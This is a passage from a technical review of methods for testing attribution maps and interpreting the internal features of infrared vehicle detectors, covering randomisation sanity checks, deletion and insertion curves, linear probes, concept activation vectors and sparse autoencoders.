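The method Li and colleagues used may also favour this result. They used Local Attribution Maps, a form of integrated gradients from *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps* (2020). Its baseline is a blurred copy of the image, which the method gradually sharpens. Blurring hardly changes a smooth patch of sky, so the patch gets almost no attribution however the network uses it. Edges and small bright points change a lot and can get high attribution. Li and colleagues do not give their baseline settings. If they kept the standard ones, the maps would have shown influence mainly at edges and textures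 for almost any network.

The maps led them to design a new layer that handles such fine detail differently in each part of the image. Adding it to DNANet cut the rate of false-alarm pixels on one dataset from 6.3 to 1.5 per 100,000. This improvement fits their interpretation, but the layer could have helped for other reasons. The maps give an auditor good reason to suspect that the scene around a small target affects its detection, and to test this directly.

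Detectors that process several frames can also use changes in a pixel's brightness over time. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* describes an attribution tool whose results supported the importance of this temporal profile. A map of a single frame cannot show this cue.

### Cleaner maps of tiny objects

Medical researchers have tried to repair the maps for objects too small for the maps to show well. *SAM-Sode* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined a detector that finds tiny bacteria against complicated circuit patterns, using 2,524 images with 57,472 marked boxes. Integrated gradients produced scattered points, while Grad-CAM filled the whole box, even with its averaging restricted to the cells inside that box. An infrared target of a few pixels would cause the same two problems.

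SAM-Sode uses the strongest points of the map as prompts for SAM 3, a general network that outlines objects. For each point, SAM 3 also receives the detector's box and ten random crops of the surrounding image, and the software keeps only the area common to all ten outlines. It then checks how well that area fits the true box and how strongly its brightness differs from the rest of the box, and removes points whose outlines do poorly on either check. In the published examples, the remaining points follow the shapes of the bacteria closely, and the bright spots at the corners of the boxes are gone.

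The cleaned map looks better but is less useful for finding out what the detector relies on. SAM 3 outlines an object whether or not the detector used its outline. If a detector relied only on a tank's exhaust, SAM 3 could turn a point on the exhaust into an outline of the whole hull. The checks also favour areas that match the true box and stand out from their surroundings, so they may delete a real background cue as noise. Tan and colleagues call the corner spots false signals, but they did not test whether the spots were Grad-CAM errors or places the detector used. An auditor using such a method should keep the original map next to the cleaned one.

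## Testing whether an attribution map is faithful

An attribution map is faithful if it marks what the detector actually uses, even if that makes no sense to a person. In infrared, a map that highlights the vehicle may still be unfaithful, because it can do so without depending on the detector. A warm truck on cool ground appears as a bright patch with a sharp border. Without any access to the detector, a program that marks every pixel above a certain brightness would highlight the truck's body, and an edge finder, which marks abrupt changes in brightness, would trace its outline. Either picture could pass for an attribution map.

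In *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), Ni, Kühnel and Jiang used attribution maps alone to infer which cues a detector relies on. They trained a modified YOLOv8 on long-wave infrared images of road crossings to detect people with wheelchairs, pushchairs or luggage, so that traffic lights could give them more time to cross. Each labelled box contains both the person and the object. Maps made with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, were bright around both, especially in the area connecting them. Ni and colleagues concluded that the detector had learned the relationship between the person and the object, and that their relative position is critical for accurate detection.

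But the area connecting a person and a wheelchair is also roughly the centre of a box around both. Hogan found that when a YOLOv5 detector was confident, its Grad-CAM maps were concentrated near the centre of the object, which he attributes to the way YOLO detectors predict the centre of each box. The maps might therefore look much the same if the detector recognised only the wheelchair. Ni and colleagues report no test that could distinguish between the two explanations.

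### Randomising the weights

If an attribution map depends on what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test of this for image classifiers. For a detector, the test has four steps.

1. Make a map for one detection and note which candidate box it came from.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make a new map for the same candidate. The damaged detector will rarely return the original box, so the auditor has to select the candidate by its position in the grid.
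3. Randomise the layer before that as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised layers in networks trained on everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. This changed the maps made with plain gradients and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, produced the same maps however many layers the team randomised.

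With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. The test result therefore depends on whether the similarity measure includes the signs. Suppose the trained network gives the exhaust, wheel, hull and ground attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1, and the randomised network gives them 4, 3, −2 and −1. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the values, is 1 if the auditor ignores the signs but only 0.2 if the auditor keeps them. Software that displays only the size of each attribution would draw identical maps for the two networks.

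The bird remains visible in the map because integrated gradients multiply each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues found that the image dominates this product, particularly when most of the background is zero, as in the handwritten digits. The background in infrared images can also be close to zero. With a black baseline, ground at grey level 10 and a vehicle at 180, random gradients of equal average size would still make the vehicle's attributions 18 times as large as the ground's. A baseline of local background has other advantages but makes this problem worse, because ground that matches the baseline gets zero attribution and the map highlights the vehicle whatever the detector has learned.

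Gradient maps can also show edges when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this with a single layer of random 3 by 3 weights followed by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A pixel's gradient then depends only on which of the nine units around it are active, so it is the same across uniform ground but changes at the edge of a hull.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues extended the test to three detectors trained on COCO. They examined 15 detections and scored the maps of the fully randomised detectors on six criteria. A method lost a point, for instance, if its map traced edges or still highlighted only the object. The maximum score was 7, including a point for meeting at least one criterion.

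| Method | EfficientDet-D0 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of attribution method. With SSD512, the maps behaved like edge detectors. With Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that remained after randomisation. The paper is inconsistent about what counts as a pass. Its results section says all the methods passed the weight test, but its conclusion says only EfficientDet-D0 passed both this test and the one with shuffled labels. The scores support the conclusion's more cautious account.

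Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector has no ReLU functions. The method works by blocking negative gradients at ReLUs, so without them it reduces to plain gradients. The same should apply to YOLOv5, which uses SiLU instead. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that passes or fails on one detector will do the same on another.

Masking methods such as D-RISE use only the detector's outputs, so their maps should become noise once the detector is randomised and no longer finds the object. The randomisation test takes little compute, though, and *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* includes it for a patch-insertion method with the transformer detector DETR.

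Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the original failures may come from the test tasks rather than the methods. If an image contains one object on an empty background, a map may stay in place because there is nothing else to highlight. Their version of the test uses combined images that contain several objects or parts of objects, and Padmanabhan and colleagues note that guided backpropagation passes it. Nearly all the DSIAC videos show a single vehicle, so frames with two vehicles would make a fairer test.

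Small targets make the result harder to interpret. *DExT* reports that the maps of a small hook in sonar images changed less between an untrained and a trained detector than the maps of a chain did. The detector's design may be part of the reason. In the layer just before the detection head, a candidate's score depends only on features in or near its own cell, so gradients elsewhere are zero whatever the weights. A distant vehicle can fit inside one cell, and ODAM would then mark that vehicle even if the network's weights were random. Only the sign and strength of the map could change, so the auditor has to compare those instead of its position.

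### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data whose labels they had shuffled. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains how a network connects images with labels should differ between these networks and ones trained on the true labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, and integrated gradients kept the digit's shape but changed the signs of the values.

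Padmanabhan and colleagues ran this test on an SSD detector that finds marine debris in sonar images, which, like infrared images, have one channel and little fine detail. They randomised the class labels, added noise to the box positions, and trained the detector until its mAP50 on the training images reached 80 per cent. All four methods passed, although for some objects the maps differed only in strength and texture. The team therefore suggests running the checks separately for each class.

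If an auditor shuffles only the class labels in the training data, the detector still learns to find vehicles. Attribution maps for the box position therefore need not change, so the test is informative only for the class maps. With DSIAC, the auditor would also have to give every frame in a video the same shuffled label, because giving different labels to nearly identical frames would force the detector to memorise noise. The test needs the training data and a full training run, so in practice only the developer may be able to do it.

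### Deletion and insertion curves

Randomisation can reveal that a map doesn't depend on the detector, but it can't confirm that a map marks the right regions. Deletion and insertion curves test this by altering the image's pixels in the order the map ranks them. Both come from *RISE* (2018), the classifier method that D-RISE builds on.

In the deletion test, the auditor covers the patches that the map ranks as most important first, runs the detector after each step and plots the score against the share of patches covered. If the map is faithful, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. In the insertion test, the auditor starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order. The score should then rise quickly and the area should be large. Petsiuk and colleagues plot D-RISE's measure of similarity to the original detection instead of a class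 score.

In the example below, a crop around a tank has ten patches, and the auditor changes two at a time.

| Share of patches changed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map's order | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Insertion, map's order | 0 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
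| Insertion, random order | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The area is the step width times the sum of the scores, with the first and last scores halved. For the first row, that is 0.2 × (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.23. The map does better than a random order on both tests.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27 per cent of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier no longer recognises the bird at all. That is exact only if the score stays at 1 until 27 per cent of the pixels are deleted and then drops straight to zero. In the first row of the table, the score has halved after 20 per cent of the pixels are deleted and is still slightly above zero after 80 per cent.

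The starting score also affects the area. A detection that starts at 0.30 and never rises can't have a deletion area above 0.30, so even a useless map would score better than the random order in the table. Dividing each area by the starting score makes weak and strong detections comparable.

Small targets have few pixels to delete. An average DSIAC vehicle at 2,000 metres covers about 360 of the frame's 307,200 pixels. If the auditor deletes 5 per cent of the frame at a time, the first step is over 40 times the size of the vehicle. Every map that ranks the vehicle near the top then gets almost the same area under the curve, whether it favours the exhaust or the wheels. Restricting the test to the vehicle and its surroundings helps, but the patches still have to be small. Three patches of 10 by 12 pixels would cover the vehicle, but they can be deleted in only six orders, so a random map has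 a one in six chance of matching the best order. Patches of 3 by 3 pixels would give 40 steps, but covering a single patch might hardly affect the score.

The auditor also has to decide what to record when the box moves or disappears. In *DExT*, Padmanabhan and colleagues either followed one candidate box or looked for a match in the detector's final list of boxes. With the second method, they recorded a class score of zero if no box of the same class had an IoU above 0.9 with the original. For a box of 30 by 12 pixels, a shift of one pixel across and one pixel down reduces the IoU to 0.80, so this small shift would count as a complete loss. A detection just above the reporting threshold may also vanish from the list after almost any change, which makes even a poor map look faithful. Following the raw score of one candidate avoids both problems.

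Low contrast weakens the test. If a hull is ten grey levels brighter than the ground, filling a patch of it with local background changes the pixels by only ten levels, and sensor noise after gain control may be half that.

### The pointing game

The pointing game counts how often the strongest point of a map lies inside the true box around the object. Zhao and Chan used it to compare ODAM with other methods, but acknowledged that it penalises a correct map of a background cue. It measures plausibility, meaning agreement with what a person expects to see, and a program can score well without examining how the detector reached its decision. At night, picking the hottest pixel in the frame would score a hit on every vehicle with a running engine, provided nothing hotter was in view. Picking the centre of the detector's own box would also nearly always score a hit.

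The chance of a random hit depends on how much of the image the map covers. A random point in the full image would land on a distant DSIAC vehicle only about once in 850 frames. Hogan's Shapley maps, however, covered only the target's box enlarged by 50 per cent. If both width and height grew by that much, the original box fills 44 per cent of the enlarged one, and a random point would score a hit nearly half the time. Coarse maps can cause false misses, since the centre of the correct cell may lie just outside a very small box.

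### Hogan's tests of a drone detector

Hogan ran three tests on a Grad-CAM explainer for YOLOv5. Two used visible-light images from drones, and the third used images from a road vehicle.

For the model-dependency test, Hogan randomised the weights of the convolutional layers one after another, starting near the input, and the maps for cars changed noticeably. He counts this as a pass, but he compared the maps by eye. Starting near the input also makes the test easier to pass, because randomising the early layers changes every feature map after them, so even a method that ignored the class score would produce a different map. Adebayo and colleagues' procedure avoids this by starting at the output.

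For the data-dependency test, Hogan added random noise to each image rather than shuffling the labels. The noise was heaviest where the map was strongest. When the detector was run again, about 38 per cent of the boxes no longer had a match with an IoU above 0.5, and the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by 77.5 per cent on average. These effects are large, but Hogan reports no comparison with the same amount of noise in other places. Heavy noise anywhere on a small car could hide it, so the detector could miss the car even if the map had marked the wrong part of it.

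For the wrapping game, Hogan selects the pixels above a certain percentage of the map's maximum, draws the tightest convex outline around them and calculates its IoU with the object's true shape. He repeats this for a range of percentages and reports the highest average. Grad-CAM reached 0.355 on summer images and 0.37 on winter ones. DetDSHAP reached 0.58, though Hogan warns that the data differed slightly.

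The wrapping game is stricter than the pointing game but has the same flaw. If a detector relied entirely on an exhaust 3 pixels across, a faithful map would cover 9 of the vehicle's 360 pixels and score 0.025. A brightness threshold could outline the whole warm hull and score close to 1.

### When the criteria disagree

Attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between such explanations was below 0.5. Faithfulness tests also disagree with each other, so they may not settle which explanation an auditor should trust.

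Part of the disagreement comes from the fill. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports deletion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, which are greyscale like infrared images. It compares three fills with attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's calculations without painting over it. The table gives the deletion areas for a random order and for the two best methods, including Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients.

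| What replaces the patch | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below the normal range | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White, far above the normal range | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| The image's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Nothing (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With the black fill, the best maps hardly beat a random order, and one method, HiResCAM, did slightly worse than random. Poolpol and colleagues think that the unnatural patches disrupted the network wherever they were placed. The top two methods also swapped places between fills, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the more important result is that the black fill removed any clear gap from random. A convolutional detector such as YOLOv8 has no attention masking of this kind, so the auditor has to choose a fill. Poolpol and colleagues also say that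 patch size influences deletion results, but they did not vary it.

A method can also do well on one test and badly on another. *DExT* ranked guided backpropagation first of four methods overall on deletion and insertion with Faster R-CNN, but it scored only 1 out of 7 in the later weight-randomisation test. Its class maps ranked last when Padmanabhan and colleagues deleted pixels and tracked a single candidate, but first when they inserted pixels and tracked the final list of boxes.

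Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur even without measurement error. They compare three accepted criteria:

- Sufficiency is the score of the full image minus the score with only the marked regions visible. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the score of the full image minus the score with the marked regions hidden. Higher is better.
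- Infidelity is the average of (change predicted by the map − actual change)² over many alterations of the image. Lower is better.

For any two of these criteria, there is a model and an input for which they rank two explanations in opposite order. Suppose a detector scores a tank 0.90 if the image shows at least one hot part (the exhaust or the engine deck) and at least one distinctive shape (the turret or the gun barrel), and 0.10 otherwise.

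| Marked regions | Only these visible | These hidden | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust and turret | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Exhaust and engine deck | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Two attribution maps score differently on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, although both describe the detector correctly. The map that highlights the exhaust and turret scores higher on sufficiency because those features together are enough for a detection, while the map that highlights the exhaust and engine deck scores higher on comprehensiveness because the detection fails without them.

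Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open, and that people should justify them by the explanation's purpose. Their case study concerns the reasons US lenders give for refusing credit, but the argument suits an audit well. If the auditor wants to know whether the detector will miss a tank with a cold engine, comprehensiveness and deletion are the relevant measures. If the auditor worries that a few hot spots and a pole might trigger a false alarm, sufficiency and insertion are more useful.

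### Faithfulness and the detector's competence

The same attribution method may be more faithful for some images than for others. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, studied networks that detect faked faces. The networks detected fakes from some programs much better than fakes from others, and Grad-CAM maps were more faithful where detection was better, with a correlation of 0.94. Biswas measured faithfulness with a method based on ranking individual regions, because the standard deletion curve is unreliable when scores are saturated. A score very close to 1 may barely change when an important region is removed.

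If this relationship carried over to infrared, maps would be least faithful at thermal crossover, at long range and in heavy clutter, where an auditor most needs to know why a detector fails. Good deletion results on clear night-time frames would not justify trusting a map of a faint vehicle at 5,000 metres.

The finding comes from two convolutional networks and visible-light images of faces, so its relevance to infrared is uncertain. The correlation may also be partly an artefact of the measurement. When a network is close to guessing, hiding a region may change its score almost at random, so no map could rank the regions well. Hogan saw a similar pattern in the wrapping game, where DetDSHAP scored 0.75 for detections above 95 per cent confidence but only 0.27 for those between 30 and 35 per cent. But that game measures plausibility, so the low score could mean either that the maps were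 wrong or that the detector was relying on something other than the vehicle.

Poolpol and colleagues point out that an explanation should reflect the model's decisions regardless of how well the model performs. This is the right standard, but an auditor still has to check whether a method meets it on difficult images.

### A minimum set of checks

The evidence supports four checks before anyone uses a map to decide what an infrared detector relies on.

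1. Randomise the weights, starting at the output, for the particular detector, attribution method and explained output. Keep the signs when comparing the maps, and include frames with more than one object. If the maps barely change, reject the method.
2. Run deletion and insertion on the raw score of one candidate, with patches small enough to separate the suspected cues. Include patches of the surrounding ground, and repeat the test with a second fill.
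3. Compare the results with those of a random order, an edge finder and an order based on brightness. If the map does no better than the brightness order, it has added nothing to the observation that the vehicle is warm.
4. Report the results separately for distant, low-contrast and low-confidence targets. Average over separate videos, because neighbouring frames are not independent tests.

Shuffling the labels is also useful if the developer can retrain the detector. The pointing and wrapping games measure where a map's attribution falls, but a good score on either is not evidence that the map is faithful. A map that passes all four checks still only identifies regions, so the auditor has to alter the suspected cue to confirm what the detector is using there.

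## Reading the detector's internal features

A faithful attribution map can show that the rear of a BTR70 affects the detector's score, but the cue there could be the heat of the exhaust or the shape of the wheel arch. To tell these apart, researchers examine the activations inside the network. Some methods test for a cue the auditor already has in mind, while others sort the activations into patterns that a person then names.

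### Turning features back into pictures

Before networks learned their own features, many detectors used HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), which records the directions of the edges in each small cell of an image. One leading HOG detector gave a high score to a "car" in a photograph that showed only water. To find out why, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, looked for an ordinary image with the same features:

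x* = the image x that minimises ‖φ(x) − y‖²

Here *y* is the list of HOG features from the false alarm and φ(*x*) is the list for a candidate image *x*. Searching for *x* directly gave poor results. The paper's best method instead learned roughly 1,000 pairs of patterns, each an image patch and its HOG features. It described *y* as a mixture of a few HOG patterns, then mixed the matching image patches in the same proportions, which produced a picture that looked like a car.

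Volunteers who saw images made by inverting HOG features chose the right one of 20 classes 38 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent with the standard HOG diagram and 5 per cent by chance. When people sorted car detections by looking only at the inverted features, they did no better than the detector. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that HOG had discarded the information needed to reject the detector's false alarms, so more training data probably wouldn't help.

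An inverted picture can also show details that are not in the features. HOG stores no colour, but a version of the method trained on colour photographs often coloured grass and sky correctly because it had learned which colours usually go with which edges. A version trained on pictures of tanks might likewise include a gun barrel that was not preserved in the detector's features.

### Linear probes

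A linear probe tests whether a layer's activations contain a particular piece of information. The auditor leaves the detector unchanged and trains a very simple classifier on its activations. For a yes-or-no cue such as "hot exhaust", the probe calculates:

p = σ(w · z + b)

The vector *z* holds the activations for one candidate box, and σ is the sigmoid function. The weights *w* and the offset *b* are adjusted during training to make *p* match the labels. With *w* = (2, −1), *b* = −1 and *z* = (1.5, 0.5), *w*·*z* + *b* is 1.5 and the probe gives a probability of 0.82.

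Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, a set of tools from Intel Labs for examining models, trained two probes at each layer of a detector's decoder, the part that refines the candidate boxes. With φ_ℓ(*x*ᵢ) for the activations at layer ℓ, the two probes minimise:

class probe: Σᵢ cross-entropy(W φ_ℓ(xᵢ) + b, classᵢ)

box probe: Σᵢ smooth L1(W′ φ_ℓ(xᵢ) + b′, boxᵢ)

The probes learned to reproduce the detector's own predictions rather than the true labels. The class probe's cross-entropy loss penalises a low probability for the right class, and the box probe's smooth L1 loss penalises errors in the four box coordinates. In both Grounding DINO, which is guided by text, and DINO-DETR, which uses only images, the box probe's accuracy fell in the middle layers and then rose sharply. The class probe's accuracy dipped in the same way only when there were many classes. A probe's failure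 at one layer therefore doesn't mean that the detector has lost the information, because a linear probe may be able to read it at a later layer.

To train a probe for a hot exhaust, an auditor needs infrared frames labelled "hot" and "cold", with the same vehicles, viewing angles and backgrounds in both groups. The DSIAC collection lacks the cold frames because its vehicles are always driving, but an auditor could use its records to train probes for distance, time of day and the temperature difference between target and background.

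The small number of independent videos is a further problem. DSIAC has only 189 mid-wave videos, and a linear probe with 256 inputs can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 257 examples, barring unlucky alignments. The probe could therefore succeed by identifying individual videos, so the auditor should test it on videos left out of its training. The auditor should also repeat the test with an untrained copy of the detector, because even random layers pass on some information about brightness. Only the improvement over that copy reflects what the detector learned.

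### Concept activation vectors

A successful probe shows that the detector encodes a cue, but not that the detector relies on it. Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to measure how much a model's output changes when its activations shift in the direction that represents a cue.

1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images that serve as a contrast.
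2. Train a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector is the classifier's weight vector scaled to length one: v = w / ‖w‖.
3. For each detection of the class under study, calculate how fast the explained output *s* changes when the activations move in that direction: S = ∇s · v.
4. Report the share of detections for which *S* is positive. Repeat with vectors trained on two random sets of images, to see what share arises by chance.

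For example, if the gradient of a T72 score is (0.6, −0.2) and the vector for "hot exhaust" is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36. Because S is positive, a small step towards "hot exhaust" would raise the T72 score. If S is positive for 150 of 200 T72 detections, the concept's score is 0.75.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, object that the method finds only correlations and cannot show that a concept drives the model's decisions. This is partly unfair, because the gradient does measure the vector's effect on the output. The objection is stronger against the concept name given to the vector. If every image with a hot exhaust also shows the vehicle from behind, the vector may represent "rear view", and a positive result would not show that the detector relies on heat. The gradient can also be zero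 for a cue the detector does rely on, if that cue has already saturated the score.

For infrared, the auditor needs crops with and without the cue, taken with a similar sensor and processed with the same gain control. The crops don't need bounding boxes or vehicle class labels, and they don't have to come from the detector's training set. If the cue is a hot exhaust, the crops without it should show similar vehicles with cool exhausts, because comparing hot exhausts with random patches of desert would mostly produce a vector for "vehicle".

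### Concept relevance propagation

Probes and concept vectors find only the cues that someone thought to label. Concept relevance propagation starts from the network's own feature maps. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation by letting only selected units pass their share of the score back:

Rⱼ = Σₖ∈θ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ′ aⱼ′wⱼ′ₖ ] × Rₖ

The symbols mean the same as in the ordinary rule, but the sum includes only the units in the chosen set θ, usually one feature map. In 2022 Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues adapted the method to localisation models, which mark where objects are. For a detector, the calculation starts from the class score of one box.

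Suppose a T72 box has a score of 0.80, and relevance propagation splits that score at a late layer into 0.50 for feature map A, 0.20 for map B and 0.10 for the rest. The auditor keeps only map A's share and traces it back to the image. If 0.40 goes to the exhaust and 0.10 to the ground below, map A's contribution to this detection came mostly from the exhaust. Repeating this for every feature map would give a set of heatmaps that add up to the ordinary relevance map.

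To work out what map A represents, the auditor looks at the images in which it received the most relevance. These may not be the images in which it was most active, since a strong activation can have little effect on later layers. Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to everyday photographs and street scenes and found that models were using background features.

This method needs no concept labels, only a varied pool of infrared frames and a person to interpret them. The frames must vary because if every frame that activates a feature map shows a hot exhaust above a rear wheel, the interpreter can't tell whether the map responds to the exhaust or the wheel. A feature map may also respond to several unrelated things, in which case a single name for it would be wrong.

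### Sparse autoencoders

A network can store more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, a combination of many units. An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder to try to recover a detector's feature directions without labels.

1. **Collect activations.** Run the detector on many frames and save the activation vector *x* for each grid cell or candidate box at one layer.
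2. **Train a wide, sparse layer.** An encoder turns *x* into a longer list of values *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from it:

   z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the largest few values, such as 32 out of 2,048, and sets the others to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the size of the values in *z*.
3. **View the frames.** For each unit in the new layer, look at the frames that activate it most and suggest what they have in common.
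4. **Switch the unit off.** Set its value to zero, rebuild the activations, run the rest of the detector and compare the detections.

The fourth step needs a correction, because the autoencoder never rebuilds *x* perfectly and its errors could change the detections by themselves. Stevens and colleagues save the error, e = x − x̂, and add it back after changing the unit. For a unit with value *zⱼ* and decoder direction *dⱼ*, this reduces to a subtraction:

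x′ = x − zⱼdⱼ

If the activations are x = (5, 2) and the unit has value 3 and direction (0.8, 0.6), subtracting the unit's contribution of (2.4, 1.8) leaves (2.6, 0.2). The auditor can then see how the raw score of the same candidate box changes, or count how many vehicles the detector misses across a test set. Subtracting a step of the same size in a random direction shows how much damage any change of that size would do.

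Nandigramwar and colleagues applied the first three steps to Grounding DINO. They trained a TopK autoencoder on activations from decoder layer 4, then looked at the 64 objects in COCO photographs that activated each unit most strongly. Some units responded to kinds of animals, parts of objects or people playing on a field. One responded to hands and was often active when the detector reported a knife or a phone, even if the object was missing or unclear in the image. They suggest that the detector may sometimes use hands as a shortcut for detecting the things people hold.

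The hand unit could plausibly contribute to the false "phone" detections, but they report no test in which they switched it off. It could also be active alongside those detections without contributing. BlueGlass includes a component for altering activations, so its users could run that test.

Later applications to YOLO or DETR detectors are hard to find. The autoencoder tests described below all use visible-light images and networks that are not detectors, so their results only suggest what might happen with an infrared detector.

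Training an autoencoder needs no labels but many activations. A YOLOv8 detector with 672 grid cells per frame would produce 174 million vectors from the 259,200 mid-wave frames of the eight DSIAC vehicles. However, those frames come from only 144 videos, and only a few cells in each frame contain any part of a vehicle, so the autoencoder could reduce its error most by representing scrubland in detail. Sampling more of the vehicle cells would help, although the auditor should keep enough background to find a unit for the track or treeline.

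### Testing the units against labels and chance

People can find a common theme in almost any set of pictures, so a convincing gallery is weak evidence that a unit has a clear meaning. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared the autoencoders' units with labels people had already given to photographs of birds and everyday objects. The autoencoders had between 128 and 4,096 units and used activations from CLIP and DINOv2, two general-purpose image networks.

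They scored each match with F1, which combines precision and recall. If 60 frames show a hot exhaust, and a unit is active in 30 of them and in 10 other frames, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.60. A concept may be spread over several units, so they also searched for small groups of units that covered it together.

Larger autoencoders match more labels by chance because they offer more units to choose from, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder. In one comparison on everyday objects, with groups of up to ten units, the remaining gain in F1 was 0.34 for an autoencoder with 256 units and 0.40 for one with 2,048. Trained autoencoders clearly beat untrained ones, but all did much worse than linear probes trained with labels. An auditor who already suspects a particular cue and has labelled examples should therefore try a probe first.

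Klotz and colleagues then used an image generator to change one thing in each photograph, such as a bird's breast pattern, or to remove one type of object. After checking, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes. A good unit should switch on when its concept appears and off when it disappears:

score = average change for added concepts − average change for removed concepts

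Each change is +1 if the matched units switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise. The everyday scenes had only removals, so their first term was zero. Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero, while trained autoencoders scored well above zero. But a better match with the labels did not always mean a better response to the edits. With TopK autoencoders on CLIP's bird activations, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 units, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply.

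The edits also affected units that should have stayed the same. Units matched to other concepts switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21 per cent is high if an auditor wants to attribute a missed tank to one cue. Some of the changes may come from imperfect edits, since about a tenth of the bird pairs that passed the automatic check were faulty.

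Two of their failures would be easy to repeat in infrared. In the first, the four top images for a unit matched to the label "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. A unit matched to "tank" could similarly be responding to the firing range. In the second, no unit captured purple underparts, which few birds in the collection have. An autoencoder trained on ordinary patrol footage may likewise have no unit for a rare cue, even if the detector relies on that cue when it appears.

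In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for units in DINOv2 that responded to nearly all the classes in a natural group, such as whales or warships, and to nothing outside it. They used random directions as a baseline.

| Source of the features | Number examined | Covering over 99% of a group |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's own units | 61,440 | 0 |
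| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 491,520 | 479 |

The autoencoders did about 80 times better than chance, which is strong evidence that they find real structure. But 479 units are only 0.1 per cent of the total. A unit that responds to just one class also gets the top score on this measure, so the comparison with random directions is more informative than the count.

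*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) gives the most reason for scepticism. One model described parts of each image in words. A language model then read the descriptions and activations for five images, guessed what a unit responded to, and used the guess to predict the unit's activations in ten other images. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 1 would be perfect.

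Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the autoencoders explained between 89 and 99 per cent of the variation in the original activations. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a person can understand the units. When the team shuffled the descriptions in one of these set-ups, the score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score does depend on matching descriptions to units. The method's results also correlated moderately with those of human volunteers (0.62), but that estimate comes from 14 images and has a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

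Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions could lower the scores, and that most standard measures of autoencoder quality hardly agree with one another. Someone auditing an infrared detector should therefore not choose an autoencoder by one measure alone.

### Testing what the units cause

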